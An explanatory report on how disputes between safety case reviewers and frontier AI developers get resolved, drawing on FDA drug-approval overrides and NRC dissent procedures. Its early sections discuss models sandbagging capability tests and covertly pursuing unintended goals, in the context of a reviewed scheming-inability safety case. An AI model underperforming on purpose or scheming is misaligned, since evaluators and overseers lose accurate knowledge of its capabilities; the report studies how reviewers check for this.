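# Resolving Disagreements Between Safety Case Reviewers and Frontier AI Developers

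## What an unresolved objection to a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical plants write them, and in those industries a regulator must approve the case before granting a license. Since 2024, researchers have proposed that frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, should write them too. A reviewer is anyone who tests the argument without having written it, such as a regulator's staff, an expert panel, a licensed verifier or an outside evaluator. When a reviewer raises an objection, the developer often answers it or changes the system. If the developer does neither, the objection is unresolved, and someone has to decide whether to release the model anyway.

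Two 2024 papers proposed safety cases for frontier AI. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) asked developers to show that the probability of their systems causing a catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold. A developer might argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model can be trusted not to cause one, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) described a process in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it and a decision-maker acts on it. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing, so the burden of proof is on the developer. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think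 they do. They also concede that an inadequate case may sometimes pass because review relies on judgment.

### A small example

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, sketched a case about hacking that is small enough to hold in the head. Its upper part has a top claim and two sub-claims:

- Top claim: deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
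- Conventional attacks: the system would not make attackers who use known methods more capable in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- Novel attacks: the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

For conventional attacks, the evidence comes from tests. The developer picks the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In one scenario, a technical non-expert uses the model to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice would. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find and exploit a planted weakness. If the non-expert with the model still falls short of the apprentice on those tasks, the results support the sub-claim.

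Nobody can test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the other sub-claim needs different evidence. The developer shows that it monitors how people use the model and what attackers are doing, that it has a written procedure for revising the safety case, and that it would respond effectively to a new threat. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through one part of this, the claim that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It allows one day for detection.

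### Defeaters, and what an objection attacks

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed a stricter way of building and examining such arguments. It centers on defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if true, would break a step of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards, since a reviewer looks for ways an argument might fail much as an engineer looks for ways a machine might fail. They call their standard for a finished case indefeasibility. It requires that the people making the case have addressed every doubt they identified and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

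Looking for objections helps counter bias, because a developer who writes a safety case wants it to succeed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues accept this and suggest giving someone else the job of arguing against the safety case, much as a court has a prosecutor as well as a defense lawyer. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommended that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases.

Who should settle an objection depends a good deal on what it attacks. Writers on assurance do not agree on labels for the different kinds, so plain descriptions are safer. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses "undercutting" only for flaws in an inference, while Bloomfield and Rushby use it for evidence that is too weak to support its claim.

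An objection to the evidence is that the tests do not show what the developer takes them to show. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether the result discriminates between the claim and its negation, and they cite a measure for this. If $p$ is the chance of seeing the evidence when the claim is true, and $q$ the chance of seeing it when the claim is false, the measure is

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

Suppose the claim is "the model cannot lift a non-expert to apprentice level" and the evidence is "the model failed the tasks". Suppose also, with invented numbers, that an incapable model would fail 95% of the time and a capable one 10% of the time. The measure is then about 0.81, which is strong support for the claim. Now suppose the testers gave the model poor tools, or a capable model might underperform on purpose (sandbagging), so that a capable model would fail 60% of the time. The measure drops to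 about 0.23, although the test result has not changed. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend putting numbers on these quantities, but a reviewer still needs to ask how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

A reviewer who objects to the inference accepts the evidence but denies that the conclusion follows from it. For example, the reviewer may agree that the model failed every task but argue that the developer's list of scenarios left out the one that matters. Bloomfield and Rushby want the sub-claims to guarantee the claim above them, which helps here because a missing scenario then shows up as a gap that somebody has to fill.

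The remaining kind of objection is about how much risk is acceptable, and it is harder to classify. Goemans and colleagues leave the definition of "unacceptable" in their top claim to an outside decision that also weighs the benefits of AI, and they call setting that threshold a normative exercise. So a reviewer who thinks the threshold is too lax is not disputing any step of the argument.

A developer and a reviewer can agree completely on the facts and still disagree about whether a model is safe enough. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1% over a deployment window as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe, while Buhl and colleagues, in a sample case, set a limit of one in ten million per year for an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Suppose the window is one year and both parties put the chance of such an event at one in 100,000. That is 100 times lower than the first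 threshold and 100 times higher than the second. Further testing would sharpen the estimate, and might end the dispute by bringing the estimate below both thresholds, but it cannot show which threshold is right. That is a value judgment, and expertise in evaluating models gives a reviewer no special authority over it.

Google DeepMind published a case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that such harm would require both top human-level stealth and situational awareness (roughly, a grasp of its own circumstances), and that tests showed the model lacked what was needed. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They objected to the evidence because the tests only weakly confirmed that the model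 lacked these abilities in deployment, and they found no proof that it had not deliberately underperformed on them. They objected to the inference because severe harm need not involve stealth. In 2024, for example, one faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems under ordinary oversight. The case also did not define "severe harm", and DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers therefore had to adopt their own definition before they could start (losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident).

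### How an objection ends

Suppose a reviewer of the cyber case doubts that the developer would notice a new kind of attack within a day. The developer might answer with, for instance, records of realistic drills in which its staff caught unfamiliar attacks in hours. If the records persuade the reviewer, the objection, or defeater, is itself defeated, and a careful developer documents the exchange in the case.

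The developer might instead accept the objection and fix the problem. It could buy better threat intelligence or release the model only to vetted customers. It could also rewrite the claim to allow three days for detection, if it can show that three days is soon enough.

Some doubts cannot be removed with reasonable effort. Assurance 2.0 allows these to remain as residual doubts if someone examines them, assesses the risk and knowingly accepts it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues had difficulty applying this to the detection claim. Assessing the risk means estimating how likely an undetected attack is and how bad it would be, but the developer relies on monitoring because nobody can describe these attacks in advance. The researchers also found no method in Assurance 2.0 for carrying out the assessment.

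If further investigation neither confirms nor refutes the doubt, the objection stays open. A single open question about response times is then enough for the detection claim to count as unsupported, along with every claim that rests on it, up to the top claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

Taken literally, this would rule out most safety cases. Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in their seven-component fragment would require about 99.3% confidence in each component ($0.993^7 \approx 0.95$), and they doubted that anyone could reach that level for frontier AI. Their calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the claim depends on all of them, so a case with several separate lines of support might do better. Still, a real case will nearly always reach the decision-maker with some doubts unresolved. Counting these doubts does not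 help much either. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation that records resolved defeaters against the total, so that 7|8 means seven of eight are resolved, but the score is the same whether the eighth is minor or fatal.

Whether a residual doubt is resolved depends on who accepted it. Bloomfield and Rushby require "a conscious decision" about each one. The reviewer's objection is resolved if the reviewer agrees that the remaining risk is tolerable, but not if only the developer thinks so, however the documents describe it. The DeepMind review ended in roughly this position. DeepMind had listed defeaters to its own case and maintained that the case would hold for the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the risks, and they objected that it had neither quantified them nor explained why they were acceptable. Nobody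 was responsible for settling the disagreement.

### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

The theory of arguments does not cover how to proceed from this point, which depends on institutions. Institutions differ in who decides, what happens to deployment in the meantime, who may appeal, and what becomes public.

The reviewer and the decision-maker may be different people. Buhl and colleagues sketch a scheme in which a company's review team evaluates the safety case and senior management makes the decision. A regulator may do both. Where the roles are separate, someone with higher authority can override the reviewers' recommendation, in either direction. An override seems more defensible when the dispute is about how much risk is acceptable than when it is about whether a test was sound. If the decision-maker doesn't say which kind of dispute it was, the override is very hard to judge.

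The default rule determines whether deployment may go ahead while an objection is unresolved. An objection or appeal that puts the contested action on hold has suspensive effect. A single scheme can have different defaults for a reviewer's objection and a reviewer's silence. The American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced in November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a covered model, with a possible 30 more. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer could generally deploy only if it carried out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could deploy.

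A developer may want to appeal a refusal, and reviewers may want to appeal an override. The kind of appeal matters as much as the right to one. In judicial review, a court checks that the decision was lawful and reasoned. It would ask whether the decision-maker considered the objection about detection times and gave reasons for rejecting it, but would not work out for itself how fast the company can detect an attack. In merits review, the appeal body may judge the objection itself and replace the original decision with its own.

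An institution can publish its decision alone or with the objection. It can also adopt a "comply or explain" rule, which requires anyone who refuses a recommendation to give reasons publicly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes that government bodies or accredited third parties validate safety cases and that a registry store the verified ones. But if the registry holds only verified cases, its readers would never see a contested one. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues favor open review, and they could do their own work only because DeepMind had published its safety case. They also worried that public criticism might discourage developers from sharing future cases.

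### Who reviews frontier models now

Developers test their own models and bring in a few outside evaluators, largely on the developers' own terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that most third-party assessments rely on public information, and that when evaluators do see non-public material, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The closest precedent Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found for their review of a written safety argument was work by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, on Anthropic's risk reports.

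Time is also short. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, says that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. A voluntary standard among evaluators states that 20 or more are often necessary. One round of the DeepMind review took six people about four person-months. Running biology tests and critiquing an argument are different jobs, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a developer on a release schedule is unlikely to wait months for each exchange with its critics.

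No law yet requires developers to use outside evaluators before release, NPR reports, and the European Union's AI Act, which gives the European Commission enforcement powers over frontier models, recommends the practice without requiring it. Developers in the United States don't legally need government approval to release a model either. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order states that the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. OpenAI said that week that it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

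The arrangement looks less voluntary in practice than in its text. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a July CNBC report, cites two unnamed people who said that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. It also reports that OpenAI had restricted its GPT-5.6 release at the administration's request. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and the administration had still not published the framework. Several bills in Congress would require evaluation before deployment, but none had become law by late November, according to *United States*, by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. Federal statute therefore does not stop an American developer from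 releasing a model over its reviewers' objections, but it is much less clear whether the White House would let the developer choose its customers.

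## The FDA: when leadership overrules scientific reviewers

Unlike an AI developer, a drug company in the United States cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company, which the FDA calls the sponsor, submits its trial results with an argument that the drug is safe and effective for a particular use. This application serves much the same purpose as a safety case. FDA scientists review it and recommend approval or refusal, and their superiors usually, but not always, follow the recommendation. Because the FDA has to publish internal disagreements about the drugs it approves, outsiders can follow a few of these disputes closely.

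### From reviewer to Commissioner

*Agency Scientific Dispute* (Unger, 2016) describes how, in 2016, an application for a new neurology drug went through several levels of the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER). Ellis Unger directed one of the offices involved.

- Statisticians, pharmacologists and other specialists each reviewed their part of the application.
- The Division of Neurology Products reviewed the application as a whole and made a recommendation.
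- The Office of Drug Evaluation I, which Unger headed, normally made and signed the decision.
- The Office of New Drugs supervised Unger's office and five others like it.

Above them were the director of CDER and the Commissioner, a political appointee who heads the agency. Most applications never needed a decision from either, but a center director can take over a decision. The FDA tells its staff that the decision-maker may change while a disagreement is being resolved, and it wants everyone involved to know who the decision-maker is.

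A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if the decision is late. The FDA had set a target date of May 26, 2016 for deciding on eteplirsen, a drug for muscular dystrophy. Its staff could not agree, the date passed, and patients could not buy the drug until the FDA approved it that September. Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, a developer could deploy its model if the government missed its deadline.

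### How staff and sponsors appeal

*Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016), a memo to the Commissioner from Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist, describes the staff procedures in force at the time. A reviewer who disagreed with a decision was supposed to try informal discussion first. If that failed, the reviewer could send a written dispute statement to the manager one level above the decision-maker. That manager had to answer in writing, and the reviewer could keep appealing as far as the center director.

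A dissenter could ask for a temporary panel if the dispute might seriously affect public health. One member had relevant technical expertise, one came from a list the dissenter supplied, and one came from outside the FDA if possible. The panel advised the center director, who made the final decision. The director and the center's ombudsman also judged whether the dispute was serious enough to need a panel.

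After that, the dissenter could appeal to the Commissioner's office. A standing board, which the chief scientist chaired, checked whether the center had considered the relevant evidence and had given the dissenter a fair chance to argue. The board was not supposed to say whether the dissenter was right. The Commissioner then decided whether to send the dispute back to the center. So this was closer to judicial review than to merits review, even though it took place inside the agency. (The FDA issued a newer version of the agency-wide procedure in May 2021.)

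Sponsors have their own way to dispute FDA decisions. When the FDA refuses an application in its current form, it sends a complete response letter that lists its reasons. The sponsor can fix the problems and resubmit, or request formal dispute resolution, which takes the disagreement above the division to the office or the center. According to FDAnews' *FDA Guidance Outlines Formal Dispute Appeal Process* (2017), the agency aims to answer within 30 calendar days, and sponsors can use the same procedure to contest a clinical hold, which stops a trial. The FDA notes that its guidance gives nobody any rights and does not bind the agency.

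Outsiders can also ask the Commissioner's office for a supervisory review; FDA's *Requests for Review Under 21 CFR § 10.75* (2016) explains the procedure. Beyond that, a sponsor can request a formal hearing and challenge a final refusal in court. The FDA has rarely sent a scientific dispute to a public board of inquiry, as it did with the sweetener aspartame. The drug stays off the market during an appeal, so a sponsor gains nothing by prolonging it.

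The two routes are not equally likely to be used. A sponsor has a strong reason to contest a refusal. But when a senior official approves a drug over the reviewers' objections, the sponsor has what it wanted, and the people most likely to appeal are the reviewers, who work for that official.

### Eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that affects about one in 3,600 boys. Their muscles make almost no dystrophin, a protein, and they gradually lose the ability to walk and die young of heart or breathing failure. Before 2016, the FDA had not approved any drug for it. Sarepta Therapeutics had designed eteplirsen for about 13% of patients, to make their muscle cells produce a shortened, partly working dystrophin.

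Sarepta's best hope was accelerated approval. Under this procedure, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement that stands in for a benefit the patient would feel. The effect must be "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit, and the sponsor must keep studying the drug afterwards to confirm that benefit. No regulation defines "reasonably likely". Everyone at the FDA accepted dystrophin as a suitable surrogate, so the dispute was about whether eteplirsen produced enough of it.

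The main trial had 12 patients. After 24 weeks, those on the drug could not walk measurably further in six minutes than those on placebo. A 2013 paper about the trial reported large gains in dystrophin, and Sarepta publicized them, which raised the hopes of many families. Both sides of the dispute inside the FDA later agreed that the findings were unreliable. With the agency's help, Sarepta improved its tests and took new muscle samples after 180 weeks, in which dystrophin averaged 0.93% of the normal level. Only three patients still had usable samples from before treatment, so it was hard to tell how much of this small amount the drug had produced.

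Janet Woodcock, the director of CDER, was involved from early on. Reviewers joined her in meetings with patient groups, which one reviewer described as intimidating, and she later told Borio's board that she had been leaning towards approval as early as 2014. On April 25, 2016, a committee of outside advisers met in public to discuss the drug. Woodcock told them that regulators work hard to avoid approving drugs that don't work but rarely think about the opposite mistake of refusing a drug that does, which mostly harms patients. The committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. Three of the six votes in favor came from the consumer representative and the two patient representatives. On May 4, before the reviewers had finished drafting their reviews, Woodcock told them that she intended to approve the drug.

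Unger and other senior colleagues urged her to wait for samples from another trial. She agreed, and on June 3 she wrote to Sarepta that if those samples showed a "meaningful increase" in dystrophin, the FDA expected to approve the drug within four business days. She did not specify how large the increase had to be. The results came from 12 patients after 48 weeks of treatment, and nobody disputed the quality of the trial. The average increase was between 0.22% and 0.32% of the normal level, depending on how the analysts handled values too low to measure. It was statistically significant, so the drug did raise dystrophin, but only very slightly.

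Unger thought that patients would need roughly 10% of normal dystrophin to benefit, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive. He accepted that some patients might benefit from less, but argued that a possibility did not amount to "reasonably likely". Woodcock replied that the published studies relating dystrophin to symptoms were too unreliable to support a cut-off, and that anything between an undetectable level and 10% was probably very important. She described this as her own medical and scientific judgment, backed by 30 years at the agency.

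The new trial answered the objection about how much dystrophin the drug produced, but it could not show how much was enough. If the June letter had set a threshold of 1%, for example, Woodcock would have had to refuse the drug or explain publicly why she had changed her mind. Because the letter used only the word "meaningful", both sides could read the same result as support.

Woodcock signed her decision on July 14. Unger finished his own review two days later and appealed on July 18. With her agreement, he had skipped the advisory panel. It would have advised Woodcock, who had already made up her mind, and could have delayed the drug by another 50 business days.

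The board found that Unger had been given ample opportunity to make his case, as he conceded, and that Woodcock had considered the evidence, so it recommended against sending the dispute back. But it was plainly uncomfortable with the process. Reviews at the FDA normally start with the staff and move up, but Woodcock had pushed for a particular outcome from the top. When she circulated her draft decision, only one member of the review team, John Jenkins, the director of the Office of New Drugs, criticized it in any depth. Unger and another reviewer told the board that by then they had seen no point in doing so.

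The board also found a gap in the procedures, which were designed for the center director to judge other people's disputes, but here she was a party. Unger's scientific objection had never received a formal review. If anyone had considered its substance, it was Woodcock, who had decided in her own favor. The board asked the Commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or appoint experts to do it. Borio added that she personally thought the data did not support approval.

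Califf deferred to Woodcock. He wrote that overruling a center director would be appropriate only if the available data "could not" support her decision, and he regarded this one as a matter of expert judgment. That is about as much deference as a court would show. BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016) reported that he said in November his decision had ended up being procedural, because he didn't think a political appointee should decide about individual products. By his own account, nobody with the power to reverse Woodcock independently decided whether 0.3% was enough.

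In a last attempt in September, Unger had sent Califf a note asking for the record to show that Woodcock's conclusion had no scientific basis and was "simply a judgment call" (quoted in BioSpace's *This Is Why Woodcock OKed Sarepta’s DMD Drug*). The FDA approved eteplirsen on September 19, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. This was two months after the appeal, so Unger's dissent may have delayed the approval but did not prevent it.

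Woodcock had also given the board a reason unrelated to the evidence. Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", she said, because without an approval it could not afford to keep studying eteplirsen and its other drugs. This troubled Califf, who raised it with her and concluded that she had based her decision on the science. But the override is harder to judge because she gave several reasons for it.

### Aducanumab and Elevidys

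The dispute over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was more lopsided. An FDA statistician dissented, and the outside advisers voted almost unanimously against the drug, whereas the eteplirsen committee had split roughly evenly. The FDA nevertheless gave aducanumab accelerated approval in June 2021. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) cites the aftermath as an example of how an agency can damage its reputation by overruling its advisers without adequate justification. Biogen, the drug's maker, later stopped selling it and said that it wanted to put its resources elsewhere, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about who was right.

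Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne, also from Sarepta, but a different part of the FDA, the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, reviewed it. This time, the outside advisers voted 8 to 6 that the evidence was strong enough for accelerated approval, although FDA reviewers had been skeptical going into the meeting (Lev-Ari, 2016, *Postmarketing Safety or Effectiveness Data Needed*, 2023 update). Peter Marks, who headed the center, approved the therapy over his reviewers' objections. He later overruled them again and extended the approval to patients who could no longer walk.

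Two patients died after receiving Elevidys, one in March 2025 and one in June, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs*. Sarepta suspended shipments at the FDA's request, then resumed them for patients who can still walk. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $102 million from Elevidys for early 2026. The company was also testing whether stronger immune suppression could protect the livers of patients who can't walk, the group that the second override had added, so that it could offer them the therapy again.

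The deaths alone do not prove the reviewers right. Their main objection was that Sarepta had not shown that the therapy worked, and a therapy that works can still kill some patients. But safety and efficacy are connected. When there is good evidence of benefit, a doctor can weigh it against a risk of liver failure. A newly discovered risk does much more damage to the case for a drug if the evidence of benefit was doubtful from the start.

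### Overruling staff towards refusal

Leaders also overrule their staff to be more restrictive. Vinay Prasad, who later held Marks's job, limited newly approved COVID-19 vaccines to older people and people at higher risk, although his reviewers had supported wider use. He doubted that the benefit to healthy younger people outweighed even rare harms. Unlike in the eteplirsen dispute, the staff were prepared to accept more uncertainty than the director was.

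Prasad and Marty Makary, the Commissioner, have since left the FDA. BioSpace reports that analysts at the bank Jefferies expect their departure to make the agency more lenient towards drugs for rare diseases. In one recent case, the FDA had wanted uniQure to test a gene therapy for Huntington's disease against sham surgery, but then agreed to accept an existing trial that compared patients with an outside group. BioSpace describes this as a change of mind rather than an override. Even so, an agency's threshold can change without any change in the law, and a sponsor or reviewer who loses under one director may do better under the next.

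### How often the FDA departs from its advisers

No one seems to have systematically counted how often FDA leaders overrule staff reviewers. As far as Unger knew, eteplirsen might have been the first drug for which a center director overruled both a review team and an advisory committee on effectiveness. Researchers have instead counted how often the FDA departs from its advisory committees' votes, which are public and therefore much easier to study.

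*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) covers all 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases the agency was stricter. The FDA was also more likely to disagree with a divided committee, which makes the aducanumab decision look unusual.

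The pattern was different for safety actions, such as adding a warning to a drug already on sale. The FDA departed from the recommendation in 13 of 27 meetings about these actions, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. In 12 of the 13, it did not take the recommended action within a year. Subtracting these from the total leaves about 70 disagreements, and the agency was stricter than its advisers in roughly 60 of them. So it was slower than its advisers both to let drugs onto the market and to act against drugs already there. Both patterns are consistent with a reluctance to change the status quo, although the figures cannot establish the reason.

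Daval and colleagues looked at 2010 to 2021 and seem at first to contradict this. They found that the FDA agreed with its advisers 88% of the time, but that when it disagreed, it was more likely to approve a drug the advisers had voted against. The difference is mostly a matter of how long one waits. Their figures for votes on new drugs show this:

| When the researchers checked | Advisers in favor, drug not approved | Advisers against, drug approved |
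|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 22 of 149 | 8 of 66 |
| November 30, 2022 | 5 of 147 | 20 of 60 |

One year after the vote, the FDA had been stricter than its advisers in 22 of the 30 disagreements, about the same proportion as Zhang and colleagues found using a one-year limit. By late 2022, it had been more lenient in 20 of the 25 disagreements, having approved nearly all of the drugs its advisers supported and a third of those they opposed. The median gap between a negative vote and approval was 700 days, long enough for a sponsor to run another trial. Many of these approvals therefore don't clearly override the advisers, since the evidence may have changed after the vote. But the agency rarely asked the advisers to review any new evidence, so they usually had no chance to withdraw or reaffirm their objections.

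The cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib are clearer examples. The advisers wanted the FDA to wait for trial results, but the agency approved both drugs before the results were in.

Agreement between the FDA and its committees is also weaker evidence of the committees' independent influence than it looks. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may be good at predicting what the agency will do, or that the agency may set up meetings to favor the answer it wants. Before the eteplirsen meeting, Woodcock tried unsuccessfully to change the order of the questions for the committee. The FDA also held only 18 drug committee meetings in 2021, down from 50 in 2012, which left fewer occasions for it to overrule a committee publicly.

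### Whether overrides weaken the standard

The argument for letting leaders overrule reviewers is that a center director is accountable for all of the center's decisions and can notice a fault that nobody reviewing a single drug would see. Woodcock had long thought that her reviewers were too conservative about accelerated approval in general. If she was right, always deferring to them would have repeated the same mistake indefinitely. Even the board that criticized her accepted that center directors should have the final say on some scientific questions.

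Patients' attitudes to risk matter too. A boy with Duchenne who will lose the ability to walk anyway may reasonably accept a drug that probably won't help him. In 2012 Congress told the FDA to seek patients' views and consider new approaches to evidence for rare diseases. Woodcock also pointed out that accelerated approval has to allow for some mistakes, or it would be no different from ordinary approval.

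I find this persuasive as a reason to accept more uncertainty, but it does much less to support the claim Woodcock signed. Patients' tolerance for risk helps determine how strong the evidence should be, but it has no bearing on what an extra 0.3% of dystrophin does for a muscle. If she had written that the drug would probably not help, and that patients should be free to try it anyway, she would have been making a value judgment openly, and Congress or a court could have considered whether the law allowed it. Instead, she wrote that benefit was reasonably likely, and Unger objected that the evidence did not show this.

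Trying the drug also had drawbacks. Borio noted that boys would need weekly infusions, often through a catheter left in the body. She also worried about the dose. In animals the drug had worked much better at far higher doses, and the reviewers wanted Sarepta to test at least 200 mg per kilogram a week, where its trials had used 30 or 50. Approval at the low dose could leave patients with a treatment too weak to help them.

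Critics also feared the precedent. Unger warned that approval would suggest that political pressure guided FDA decisions, and Borio expected other companies to apply before they had done the necessary research. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, accused Califf of cowardice for rejecting the appeal. The board feared that Woodcock's conduct had chilled scientific debate within the center, and one reviewer told it that at least two members of the review team had left the agency or were leaving. This harm is easy to overlook because it affects later decisions. Reviewers who expect to lose may stop writing down their objections, so the next director may never see them.

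Woodcock answered worries about weak evidence by saying that confirmatory trials would follow. Sarepta's two later drugs of the same type give some idea of how well that works. The FDA granted them accelerated approval in 2019 and 2021. Their confirmatory trial enrolled 225 boys and measured how fast they could climb four steps after 96 weeks. Sarepta Therapeutics' *Sarepta Provides Regulatory Update on AMONDYS 45® and VYONDYS 53®* (2026) reports a difference of 0.06 steps per second from placebo. If the drugs did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 31% of the time. The company also reported a more favorable analysis, of borderline significance, that left out 23 boys whose starting measurements were taken during the COVID-19 pandemic.

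The trial did not test eteplirsen, so it cannot settle the argument between Unger and Woodcock. It does show how long an approval can stay in place while doubts about it remain. Both drugs it tested are still on sale, and Sarepta has asked the FDA to convert their accelerated approvals into full ones, citing the failed trial and data from ordinary medical practice. The agency expects to decide by February 28, 2027, about seven years after it approved the first of the two.

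## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission: staff dissent channels and safeguards committee letters

In the eteplirsen dispute, Janet Woodcock in effect judged an objection to her own decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants in the United States, has more formal arrangements for dissent. An employee who disagrees with a draft can refuse to sign off on it, and one who disagrees with a settled position can ask for a panel to review it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a body of independent experts, writes public letters about the safety of new designs. None of these people can veto a license, but some can delay one.

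Five commissioners head the agency (a later section covers the President's power to remove them). The heads of most offices and regions report to the Executive Director for Operations, who runs most of the staff.

### Objecting to a draft

Before a manager signs an NRC document, it circulates among the people responsible for its contents, who sign to show that they agree. The agency calls this concurrence. In its directive on non-concurrence, the NRC (2020) set out what happens when one of them refuses:

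- The employee discusses the disagreement informally first, unless there is a good reason not to.
- The employee fills in a form with the reasons for refusing and a proposed alternative. The supervisor adds comments and may join the refusal.
- A coordinator agrees on a summary of the issues with the employee and writes an evaluation. Everyone who was asked to concur then sees it, and those who had already agreed may change their minds.
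- An approver, normally the senior manager one level above the person who will sign the document, accepts the evaluation or asks for changes.

The signer can go ahead with the document only after the approver has signed the response to the non-concurrence. In rare urgent cases the signer can go ahead sooner, but must first consult the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the program. Since the procedure covers nearly every document that goes through concurrence, a non-concurrence can delay a licensing decision, but only until management has answered, whether or not the answer persuades the employee.

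An employee who disagrees with a document can also ask to come off its concurrence list. The official copy then omits the employee's name, and the supervisor has to tell the signer about the disagreement. This does not count as a non-concurrence, so nobody has to write an evaluation. Readers of the final document may not learn of a formal non-concurrence either, because the signer decides whether to mention it.

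### Objecting to a settled position

Once the agency has adopted a position in a signed document, an employee or contractor can challenge it by filing a differing professional opinion. Someone who has lost a non-concurrence can raise the same concerns again this way. Under the NRC's (2023) directive on these opinions, a program manager first screens the filing and may try to broker a settlement. If that fails, the agency sets up a panel, normally of three people. If the submitter supplies a list of candidates, one member comes from it. The chair is a senior official, normally from another office, and the panel should as far as possible exclude anyone who helped form the disputed position.

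The panel agrees on the issues with the submitter, investigates them and writes a report, aiming to finish within 75 business days. Its conclusions aren't binding. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision and aims to give a reasoned answer within 30 business days.

As at the FDA, the official who decides may be defending the office's own work, but at the NRC an independent panel has already put its view in writing. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in *NRC's Decision Making* that the three-member panel will not have a majority sympathetic to the dissenter. This assumes that the two unsympathetic members cannot be persuaded. The larger weakness seems to be that a director can then reject even a unanimous report.

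An employee can then appeal to the Executive Director for Operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. Contractors cannot appeal. The appeal is supposed to focus on technical flaws in the decision, but the official who hears it can review the case in any way they consider appropriate, which makes the process closer to merits review than the FDA's procedure was. The program allows no further appeal, though the employee may still take safety concerns to the Inspector General, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress.

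The disputed position stays in effect during all of these steps. Any license the agency has issued remains in force, and the submitter must keep doing any work that the position requires. Senior officials are supposed to act, "as appropriate", on a filing that seems to raise an immediate danger. Otherwise, delay helps whoever benefits from the existing position.

The dissent may become public. When the case closes, the submitter can ask management to consider releasing the file, but the official who decided the case has the final say on what to release. Anyone can also request the file under the Freedom of Information Act. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported that, in a 2017 dispute over the NRC's approval of a plant owner's requests, the agency published the opinions, the panel's report and the director's decision just over three weeks after the decision. If a staff paper to the commissioners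 has a differing opinion attached, the commissioners must receive the whole file.

### Letters from the safeguards committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviews certain reactor applications whether or not an employee has raised a concern. Its role comes from the Atomic Energy Act, and NRC regulations require it to report on the parts of those applications that concern safety. The committee questions the applicant and the staff in meetings that are largely open to the public, then sends a letter with its conclusions and recommendations. A dissenting employee can also discuss an open case at these meetings after coordinating with management.

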